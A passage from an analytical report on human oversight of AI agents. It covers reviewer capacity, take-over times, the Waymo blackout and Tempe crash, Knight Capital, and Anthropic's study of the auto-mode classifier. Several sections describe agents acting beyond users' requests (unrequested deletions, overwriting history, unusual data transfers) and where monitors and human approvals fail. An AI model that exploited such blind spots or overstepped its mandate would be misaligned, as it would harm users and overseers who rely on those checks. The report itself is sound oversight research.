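| 10 | 83% | 25 minutes | 61% |
| 11 | 92% | 55 minutes | 78% |
| 12 or more | 100% | Keeps growing | Nearly all, eventually |

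Going from 10 to 11 requests an hour adds half an hour to the average wait. When the engineer is idle half the time, 22% of the answers already take longer than the 15 minutes a hospital has, but a manager who sees that idle time might assign more agents. At nine requests an hour, a second engineer sharing the same queue would cut the average wait from 15 minutes to about 50 seconds. *Queue & AI* (2026) points out that waiting also depends on how much review times vary, since one long review holds up every request behind it.

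*SARC* (2026), a design for governing agents, compares the expected wait for a reviewer with how long the action can still be easily undone. If the wait is longer, the operator has to add reviewers, escalate fewer cases, forbid that type of action, or treat every unanswered request as denied. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also suggests slowing the system down or pausing low-priority agents when reviewers can't keep up.

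*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows that if people can review only some requests, they should choose those where review would most reduce expected losses. These are not always the cases the agent is least sure about. A 1% risk of losing the database deserves attention before a 30% risk of a needless restart. When requests are reviewed in this order, each review reduces expected losses less than the one before. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) adds that reviewers tire, so escalating every action can be less safe than escalating only some.

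### The San Francisco power cut

The queue formula assumes that requests arrive independently, but they did not on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and many of Waymo's driverless taxis needed the same kind of help at once.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote worker to confirm that it can proceed, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day during a large outage, but that a spike in requests created a backlog, which delayed some answers. The company had introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller outages.

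According to Waymo's (2026) filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, some traffic signals were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual level and answers slowed down. Some cars waited at dark intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, under the regulator's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and staff or emergency crews had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo notes that some stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic.

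The city also had trouble reaching Waymo. According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), emergency dispatchers called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. A disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.

### Why a shared human backup can fail

Remote workers are a backup for the cars' software, and one group serves the whole fleet. This is economical as long as the cars need help at different times. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. But cars with the same software tend to need help in the same situations, so a single event can make many of them request it at once. This is a common-mode failure, even if every car and worker does what Waymo intended.

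In an invented example, 800 cars each ask remote workers one question an hour, and each answer takes 30 seconds. Answering them all would take about seven people. If a power cut made each car ask ten questions an hour, it would take about 67. Outsiders cannot make this calculation with real figures, because all seven companies that Senator Markey's office questioned refused to disclose how often remote workers intervene.

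The shared cause can also affect the backup directly. Waymo's facilities lost power that afternoon, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks. Waymo attributes the late answers to the number of requests and doesn't mention lost connections, but a longer outage could cause both problems. The hotline, a further backup, also became overloaded during the emergency.

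Answering requests one at a time may not clear a traffic jam either. A commentary from Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so workers might have to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate case.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so that they ask less often. Marking the area addresses the shared cause more directly, but it also means fewer human checks at dark intersections. The alert may come late, since in December requests surged about five hours after the first signals went dark. An alert triggered by the power cut itself would have given more warning.

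The incident also shows a weakness in treating unanswered requests as denied, because a car that waits in an intersection obstructs traffic. According to Senator Markey's office, several companies design their cars to reach a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling off the road, if they cannot communicate with a remote worker in time. The hospital agent needs a similar fallback. For example, if nobody answers within five minutes, it could switch the wards to their printed charts and leave the database alone.

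### How users of a coding agent intervene

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) gives some evidence on which intervention points people use when they can choose. The company analysed use of its coding agent, Claude Code, which by default asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

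Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is a stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), while 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The interruption rate doesn't measure how many serious mistakes users missed.

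Claude Code also stopped to ask for clarification, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 11% of stops were to request approval before an action. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

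In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, 73% appeared to have some human involvement and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If only the irreversible actions required approval, people would review about one action in 125. Many operators could manage that, but nearly half of the sample came from software engineering, where changes are often easy to test and undo. A hospital or a power grid may have many more irreversible actions.

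Anthropic used its own model to classify the data and could not always tell real actions from tests. It treats its estimates of human involvement as upper limits. The company argues that regulators should not require approval of every action. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the queue calculation supports it for agents that take many actions.

### Relaxing approval as the agent proves itself

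The 2026 Singapore Consensus is a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on agents recommends relaxing approvals deliberately, rather than informally as Claude Code's users did. According to the report, people cannot approve every action in a long chain, so operators should define intervention points based on each action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. They can combine approval checkpoints, live monitoring, batch review and oversight with help from other AI systems.

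Under this graduated approach, an agent gains more autonomy as it proves reliable. Developers enable the agent to pause and ask, and use data on its performance to decide when to relax approval requirements. The deploying organisation chooses the kinds of oversight that suit its work. If an agent delegates tasks to other agents, whoever runs the coordinating software has to maintain oversight along the whole chain.

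The hospital could begin by requiring approval for every restart and drop the requirement once the agent has proposed 200 correct restarts in a row by itself. A log of completed restarts would not be enough to check this, because it would omit any bad proposals that the engineer rejected.

Even an accurate record covers only the conditions in which the agent has worked. If one fault in 1,000 is of an unusual kind, there is an 82% chance that a record of 200 faults will include none of that kind. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that AI systems can cope with the variation in their data but struggle with surprises and cascading failures, which are the situations where a mistake in critical infrastructure does the most damage. Records of human oversight have the same limitation. Waymo's confirmation procedure had worked well in smaller outages, but this didn't show that it would work in a large one.

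Zhu and Cai propose a stricter test, which they call justified delegation. An operator should widen an agent's authority only where there is evidence that the agent usually succeeds and that the system can detect failures and recover safely. The hospital could obtain some of this evidence by simulating rare faults, such as a power dip that stops 20 servers at once, but simulations help only with faults that someone has thought of.

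People also perform worse in a crisis, so requiring human approval does not remove the problem. Sharma and Pursiainen note that stress and too much information narrow people's attention and lead to more misjudgements. An operator could let the agent act alone in familiar conditions and require approval again when conditions change, for instance after a model update or when more than three servers fail together. But people would then get the most requests during a crisis, when they are busiest, as happened in San Francisco. The operator therefore has to decide in advance which few actions the agent may take while it waits for an answer.

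## Can a person notice and react in time?

When an agent acts without waiting for approval, a person may still be able to stop it or reverse what it did. To succeed, that person must notice the mistake, understand it, decide what to do and act before the damage becomes unavoidable:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time to harm.

The time to harm is therefore the time a person has to notice and react. Eurasia Review also counts the time needed to confirm that the intervention worked, because an interface can show that the agent has stopped while work it delegated continues. If these steps take longer than the time to harm, the person is formally responsible for the agent but cannot prevent the harm.

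### Actions that take seconds, minutes or days

The table applies the budget to four mistakes the hospital agent might make. The response times are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Wrong action | Time to harm | Time a person needs | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes a storage volume with no delay | About a second | Several minutes | No |
| Takes the records offline by day | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | Yes |
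| Takes the records offline at night | 15 minutes | 40 minutes | No |
| Begins to corrupt a few records each night | 7 days, when the last clean backup expires | Up to 8 days | Not always |

During the day, the engineer takes two minutes to notice the alarm, four to understand the fault, one to decide and three to act. At night, the engineer also needs half an hour to reach a console.

Nobody can react in time to stop an immediate deletion. The hospital can require approval beforehand, or it can delay every deletion, as Railway does, so that staff have more time to react before harm occurs. Giving people more time is often easier than getting them to react faster. The printed drug charts also give staff more time at night.

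People can also react too late to slow damage if they check too rarely. Suppose an engineer checks a sample of records once a week, and the agent starts corrupting records just after one of these checks. The engineer finds the error seven days later and needs another day to trace it. By then, the last clean backup has expired. With daily checks, finding and tracing the error would take two days.

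Automation can also reduce the time a person has to notice and react, even when that person keeps the final decision. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* gives the example of military targeting, where software can shorten the steps leading to an attack from hours to minutes or even seconds. A person may still authorise each attack but have little time to examine the reasons for it.

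An average response time is a poor test of whether people can meet a deadline. Suppose each of the four steps takes three minutes on average, for a total of 12. If the step times are independent and exponentially distributed, so that most are short and a few are very long, the total exceeds 15 minutes in more than a quarter of cases. To finish within 15 minutes 99% of the time, the engineer would need an average total of about six minutes. Eurasia Review also warns that averages can hide occasional delays that exceed a safety deadline.

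### Watching for rare mistakes

Rare mistakes are difficult to notice. During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed signals during long watches. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem with a plain dial whose pointer moved one step every second and occasionally jumped two. Volunteers watched it for two hours and pressed a key when they saw a double jump. Mackworth reported in 1948 that they missed about one in six jumps in the first half-hour and more than one in four in each half-hour after that. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement.

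An engineer watching the hospital agent would find its mistakes harder to catch than Mackworth's double jumps because they are rarer. Mackworth's volunteers saw a double jump every few minutes, but the agent makes only about 20 wrong repairs a year, or one every 18 days on average. The engineer would see 49 correct repairs for every wrong one. A wrong repair is also harder to recognise than a double jump, because it may look just like a correct one.

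Unlike the volunteers, the engineer can use software that raises an alarm when a health check fails. With a good alarm, nobody has to stare at a screen. The vigilance problem remains for mistakes that no health check detects, such as a repair that leaves all the servers running but showing doctors yesterday's data.

People who supervise automation also lose track of what it is doing. According to *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022), drivers have trouble staying vigilant even for short periods, partly because they turn to their phones and their minds wander when the task is monotonous. After an unexpected failure, they may not have enough time to work out what is happening around them. An alarm therefore shortens the time they take to notice a failure much more than the time they take to understand it.

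### How quickly drivers take over

Automated driving provides the most extensive measurements of how long people take to resume control from a machine. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. In nearly all of the studies, participants sat in a driving simulator while the car drove itself, until the car asked them to take over or a hazard appeared. The take-over time ran from that moment until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button.

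The studies reported 520 average take-over times for different groups and conditions, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a range of 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they may have been able to react sooner. Drivers generally took longer when they had more time. In direct comparisons, a longer time budget added 1.35 seconds to the average.

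Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds to drivers' takeover time. Drivers were a second faster on their second takeover than on their first. They responded about 1.4 seconds faster to alarms that used sound or vibration than to visual warnings alone, although only a few studies compared them. Age had no consistent effect on takeover time.

The mean of 2.72 seconds is probably less time than an unprepared driver needs. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part in more than one test condition, which could have given them practice. The averages also exclude drivers who never reacted. Zhang and colleagues caution that accidents depend on the slowest responses rather than the mean, and that a fast response may also be dangerous if the driver brakes or swerves too hard. They cite an earlier review that considered anything under seven seconds too short for a fully distracted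 driver.

An engineer taking over from an agent usually has more to understand than a driver does. The driver may see a stationary car ahead, whereas AWS engineers needed 50 minutes to trace the 2025 DynamoDB outage to DNS. The driving studies are therefore more useful for showing what slows people down than for estimating how long an engineer needs.

### Looking at a hazard without reacting

Drivers can look straight at a hazard and still fail to act. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments for Volvo Cars in which 106 drivers supervised a car with highly reliable but imperfect automation. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front moved out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a garbage bag. Among 76 of the drivers, 21 (28%) crashed with their eyes on the object.

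The car's reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but neither the reminders nor explicit instructions about the system's limits prevented these crashes. Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to mistaken expectations, with drivers seeing the object but not understanding that they needed to act. After the car had driven well for half an hour, it was natural to expect that it would handle the object too.

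With only 76 drivers, the true crash rate under these conditions could be anywhere from about 19% to 39%. Some drivers may also have thought a garbage bag less worth avoiding than a car. Even so, the result is a strong argument against treating looking at a screen as proof of supervision. An engineer who sees the hospital agent restart a healthy server might assume it has found a fault they missed, and that assumption seems more reasonable the more often the agent has been right.

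Knowing about a possible malfunction does not guarantee the right response either. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (2023) describes a simulator study in which 32 drivers faced two kinds of malfunction. When the automation reached its limits in a bend, none of them kept the car out of the oncoming lane. When the car braked for no reason, 25 of the 32 failed to override the braking by pressing the accelerator. Half of the drivers had received information similar to that in a real car manual, so at least nine of these 16 must have been among the 25 who failed.

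### The Uber death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise the car and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash.

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her first as a vehicle and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and it never predicted her path correctly. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact, when it could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limits. Uber had designed the system not to apply emergency braking if that could only reduce the force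 of a crash, and to rely on the operator instead.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen the impact. The driving studies support this conclusion if the operator could have seen the woman about as early as the sensors did. A take-over time of 2.72 seconds would have left almost three of the 5.6 seconds for braking or steering. But an operator who waited for the system to recognise the emergency would have had only 1.2 seconds, less than half the average take-over time.

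The investigators called the operator's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to pay less attention to a system that usually works. Uber had made this more dangerous by reducing the crew from two operators to one and by disabling Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking while the test system was driving. A camera recorded the operators, but Uber rarely reviewed their behaviour.

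The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system, and that Uber's poor oversight of its operators was one contributing factor. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator, made Volvo's safety systems available during automated driving, and began monitoring operators' attention in real time, so that preventing a crash no longer depended on one person's attention alone.

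Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a complex automated system fails, much as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a collision. The term only partly fits the Tempe operator, because she could have watched the road. It would fit the hospital's night engineer better if managers blamed the engineer for not correcting a mistake within 15 minutes.

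### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

More time does not help if people cannot work out what is wrong. On 1 August 2012, staff at the American stockbroker Knight Capital had 45 minutes to stop a malfunctioning trading system, and the firm still lost more than $460 million. The system was conventional software, but an engineer faces the same difficulty when an AI agent acts wrongly at high speed.

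According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's investigation, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight had been installing new code on eight servers that sent orders to the stock market. A technician missed one of them, and nobody checked the work. That server still contained an old program called Power Peg, which new customer orders activated by accident. Power Peg had once stopped sending orders after buying or selling enough shares for the customer, but an earlier software change had disabled this limit.

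Power Peg turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades, roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning them. The eventual loss averaged about $10 million per minute of trading.

The first warnings were 97 automatic emails, which another Knight system began sending to a group of employees at about 8:01 a.m. They named the order-routing system and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Nobody acted on them before trading began at 9:30 or used them afterwards to find the cause, so they did not help Knight notice the fault sooner.

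When the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in one account, but the monitoring tool gave them little help in understanding what was happening. It didn't display the account's limit or raise an alarm when the position exceeded it, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account combined positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

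The account had a limit of $2 million, but no automatic control enforced it. If the $6.65 billion of positions built up evenly over the 45 minutes, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second. An automatic stop at that limit could have acted before a person had time to read the figure on the screen.

Knight's technology staff tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, and new orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too. Removing a recent change is often sensible after a sudden failure, but this failure happened because one server lacked the change.

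A better response would have been to disconnect the system from the market and investigate afterwards. This would have left some customers' orders unfilled, but staff could have done it without first diagnosing the fault. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect, and the SEC criticised the firm for this. A rule made in advance can save much of the time people need to understand a problem and decide what to do. The hospital's circuit breaker applies such a rule by stopping the agent after a repair takes the records offline.

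Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) described it as its first enforcement action under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access.

### Detection and containment in July 2026

Eurasia Review reports that the UK AI Security Institute shut down its test runs within an hour of detecting unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026. That hour includes the time people took to understand the problem and stop the runs, but not how long they took to notice it after the agents first did something wrong. An operator who records only the time from alarm to shutdown could report a fast response to an agent that had been causing damage for days.

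The institute also had two advantages that many operators lack. Its staff were running a test, so they could expect surprising behavior from the agents, and they could stop the test without interrupting a service that patients or customers needed.

Detection may become harder. Eurasia Review cites a report that the institute published in May, based on interviews with 25 experts. The report concluded that the foundations of today's oversight are likely to erode unless someone intervenes. These are expert predictions, so they cannot show how detection times will change.

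### How many agents one person can supervise

A person who supervises several agents also has to divide the time budget among them. Robotics researchers estimate how many robots one person can handle with a formula called fan-out:

fan-out = N/I + 1,

where N is the time a robot can work alone before it needs attention and I is the time each check takes.

Suppose a supervisor at a regional centre oversees agents at several hospitals. Each agent can work alone for 20 minutes, and each check takes four minutes. The fan-out, or the number of agents one person can supervise, is 20/4 + 1 = 6. While one agent works alone, the supervisor can check the other five for four minutes each and then return to the first.

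This calculation assumes that every agent needs attention at regular intervals and that the supervisor switches between them instantly. If the supervisor needs two extra minutes to recall what each agent was doing, each check takes six minutes. The fan-out falls to 4.3, so in practice the supervisor can handle four agents.

The formula also assumes that the supervisor can work without a break and still make good decisions. The Straits Times describes an eight-month study at an American technology company in which a surge in productivity from generative AI came with mental fatigue, burnout and weaker decision-making. The study did not measure fan-out, but its findings are a reason to plan for fewer agents than the formula allows.

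A larger problem is that robotics usually defines N as how long a robot can work before its performance falls below an acceptable level. This definition suits a robot that slows down or stops when it needs help. An agent that is acting wrongly may continue at full speed, so its operator has to base N on how soon the agent could cause harm.

At the hospital, the time to harm is 15 minutes. Suppose a four-minute check reveals any mistake and the supervisor needs five more minutes to correct it. If the agent makes a mistake just after one check, the supervisor will not start looking for it until the next one starts. The agent can therefore work alone for at most 15 − 4 − 5 = 6 minutes. The fan-out becomes 6/4 + 1 = 2.5, so one person can supervise two such agents instead of six.

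The centre could raise the number of agents per supervisor, or fan-out, by using software that calls the supervisor only when a health check fails. If each agent then worked alone for eight hours between calls and each call took ten minutes, the fan-out would be 480/10 + 1 = 49. The supervisor would have to rely on the health checks to find every serious mistake, and the calls would have to come at different times. If a faulty model update affected all 49 agents at once, the last hospital would wait eight hours for help.

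## Do people catch wrong actions when asked to approve them?

When an agent needs approval, nobody has to rush to stop a wrong action, because the agent does nothing until a person answers. But approval protects the operation only if that person recognises a wrong action among many right ones. The hospital calculations were based on the assumption that the engineer catches 70% of mistakes. The largest experiment on the question suggests that this figure may be far too high for routine requests.

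### One dangerous command per session

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for most individual and team subscribers, replacing approval requests with an automatic check. A language model reviews commands before they run and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with a controlled study.

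A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who worked with the agent in a test environment and answered its requests for permission. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation concerned their approvals. Approving the command did no damage because only the text on the screen had changed.

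The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. The classifier did equally well throughout.

Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor randomized when the command appeared. If it did not, the testers who had already answered 50 requests may have included more people who click through quickly. Still, Mackworth's experiments on long watches give reason to expect a decline over time.

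Anthropic also reports that its customers approve 97% of permission requests. That rate alone isn't evidence of carelessness, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of the hospital agent's repairs. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. A plan describes the aim in ordinary language and comes at a natural pause, whereas a command arrives in the middle of a task and can be hard to read. The 39% suggests that users read plans, but it doesn't measure how often they notice danger, because many rejected plans were probably harmless and the user just didn't like them.

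Many users had already stopped reviewing commands, so for them the classifier did not replace any human review. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some time either switched off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

### What a person adds to the classifier

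Anthropic gives enough figures to work out how often the testers and the classifier missed the same commands.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the human reviewer or the classifier could block a command, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%. The human reviewer alone would have stopped 13.6%, and the classifier alone 0.6 percentage points less than the two together.

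People were less likely to catch the 116 commands that the classifier missed. If the two had erred independently, people would have caught about 16 of them (13.6%). They caught six, and chance alone would produce so large a gap less than once in a hundred such studies. Commands that the classifier passed as harmless apparently looked harmless to people too, much as duplicate agents tend to fail on the same hard cases. But Anthropic does not say how many different commands the vendor used. If the 116 misses came from a handful of commands repeated many times, the result may depend more on those commands than on the two kinds of reviewer.

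Shared errors are also a smaller problem than the second check's low catch rate. The second check missed six out of seven errors, so it would have added little even if it were fully independent. Even 16 extra catches would have raised the combined figure to only 90.5%.

If these rates held at the hospital, where the agent makes about 20 wrong repairs a year, the classifier would let roughly two through. An engineer who also reviewed all 1,000 repairs a year would catch one more wrong repair about every nine years. At $8 a review, the hospital would spend about $70,000 on the engineer's time for each additional wrong repair caught.

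Poor reviewing also distorts the record used to decide whether an agent gets more autonomy. The hospital considered dropping approval after 200 correct restarts in a row. An agent that is wrong 2% of the time has less than a 2% chance of passing that test if the engineer spots every mistake. If the engineer spots only 13.6% of them, the chance rises to 58%. Software that learns from past approvals has the same weakness. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about such decisions. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so permission systems should not treat it as a stable preference.

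### How far to trust the study

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result because it sells Claude Code, and auto mode makes the product more attractive by letting the agent work for hours without interruption. A vendor recorded the testers' answers, but Anthropic's article does not list the commands, so outsiders cannot judge how easy the wrong ones were to spot.

The testers had little reason to be careful, because they were not working on their own systems. A deleted database would not have affected them, whereas the hospital's engineer would have to restore the records and explain what had happened. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful, and the commands were clearly dangerous, while a real mistake may be subtle. On balance, 13.6% is probably too low an estimate of how often an engineer who knows the system and gets few requests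 would catch a wrong action. It may be about right for someone who gets dozens of requests a day.

The study also removed an advantage that real users have, which is knowing what they meant. Earlier figures in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* suggest that this matters. In a test on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the classifier missed 17%, though with so few cases its true miss rate on such actions could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change does not clearly permit the agent to overwrite the change's history. The person who made the request is better placed to judge this than any classifier. Anthropic's employees had refused some of the 52 actions, so people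 do catch dangerous commands in their own work.

A reviewer can reach a high catch rate by blocking too many actions, and the August study doesn't report a false-alarm rate. In the earlier test, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. That rate is low enough to be practical, but it comes from a different sample and an earlier version of the classifier.

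Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence than the experiment. The company took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, and had a model grade how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that nobody had explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have done different work. The flagging could also distort the comparison. If a blocked command is enough to get a session flagged, the auto mode group would contain many sessions in which the classifier had already prevented the harm, which would lower the group's rate. Ruling this out would require measuring harm in all sessions, flagged or not.

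Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment independently. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an outside test of the classifier version with the 17% miss rate, used deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a considerably higher miss rate, particularly when the harm came through file edits the classifier did not check. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that constant requests for approval do not produce safe behaviour. He points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim that auto mode resists malicious instructions hidden in what the agent reads.

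Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. This advice can be right despite the study's results if people examine rare requests much more closely than routine ones. For the hospital's restore from backup, a mistake costs $500,000 and a daytime review costs $500. If the classifier catches 89% of wrong restores, about 0.22% of those it allows are still wrong, so each allowed restore carries an expected loss of about $1,120. A review is worthwhile if the engineer catches at least 45% of the remaining mistakes. The testers caught 5% of what the classifier missed. An engineer who sees one such request a month may well catch nine times that share, but we can't confirm this from the study because its testers answered a stream of routine requests.

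### Fewer requests, better results?

People did better in a shorter and simpler experiment. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a study in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the request.

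This task was easier than the testers' in several ways. More than a third of the actions were unwanted, so participants soon had reason to be suspicious, and each request described the action in plain language. Participants made only 18 decisions and spent about eight seconds on each. Even so, 35% let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet that nobody had asked it to touch. Some other approvals are hard to call mistakes. For example, most participants allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome.

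Reducing the number of requests did not help in this experiment. A second group of 44 people answered only the ten requests that a model passed on to them, including all seven unwanted actions, and blocked 53.9% of those unwanted actions. A third group of 35 people first set their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They mostly chose "ask me first", which only postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions when the assistant asked. Yan extended recruitment only for this group, so its results are less comparable with the others.

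People can also miss errors in an agent's finished work and still feel sure they checked it well. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers built small features with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic tests did not reveal. The programmers knew that the tests covered only basic functions, yet they found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. An operator therefore can't use a reviewer's confidence to decide which approvals need a second look.

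Time spent was a better sign of whether a programmer had fixed the hidden defect. Those who fixed it took 10.8 minutes on average, and those who missed it took 5.8. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair itself. Success rose with skill in the programming language, from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

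A visible failure made people more alert, though perhaps not for long. When a task with a failed test came immediately before one with a hidden defect, the programmers fixed the defect in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The numbers are small and the tasks varied in difficulty, so the result needs to be replicated. If it holds, a hospital engineer would be most careful just after a wrong repair and would relax after the next correct one.

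Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who did not. Knowing the danger evidently isn't enough to prevent careless approval, although heavy users of agents may simply both hear of more incidents and approve more requests. The participants were volunteers describing their own habits, so they probably appear more careful than they are.

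An approval request sometimes lacks the information a reviewer needs. A command to run a clean-up script looks the same whether the script deletes temporary files or patient records. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested automatic approvers on pairs of tasks with the same request and command, where the command was dangerous in one task and harmless in the other. Approvers that relied on the text blocked the command in both. A person who reads only the text would also have to guess. Showing reviewers more of the agent's work does not always solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people reading a detailed log of an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. A redesigned display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on accuracy.

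### Radiologists who follow a wrong suggestion

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, affects even people who examine each case closely. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studied it in 27 radiologists of varying experience. Each read 50 mammograms and scored them on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a score for each one. Its suggestions were right for the first 10 images, which served as training, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

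| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions about twice as often as the least experienced, but they still misjudged more than half of the images that came with one. Every reading came with a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how many of the 12 images the radiologists would have misjudged without one. Some of the fall in accuracy may be due to harder images.

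*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* is a smaller study that compares readings with and without AI. Nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels in brain scans from 20 cases, with and without software that sometimes marked a healthy vessel as suspicious. Inexperienced readers rated these healthy cases as clearly normal in 63% of readings without the software, but in only 23% when the software marked them. Very experienced readers did so in 63% of readings either way. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings, but the result is encouraging for operators who can assign their most experienced people to review.

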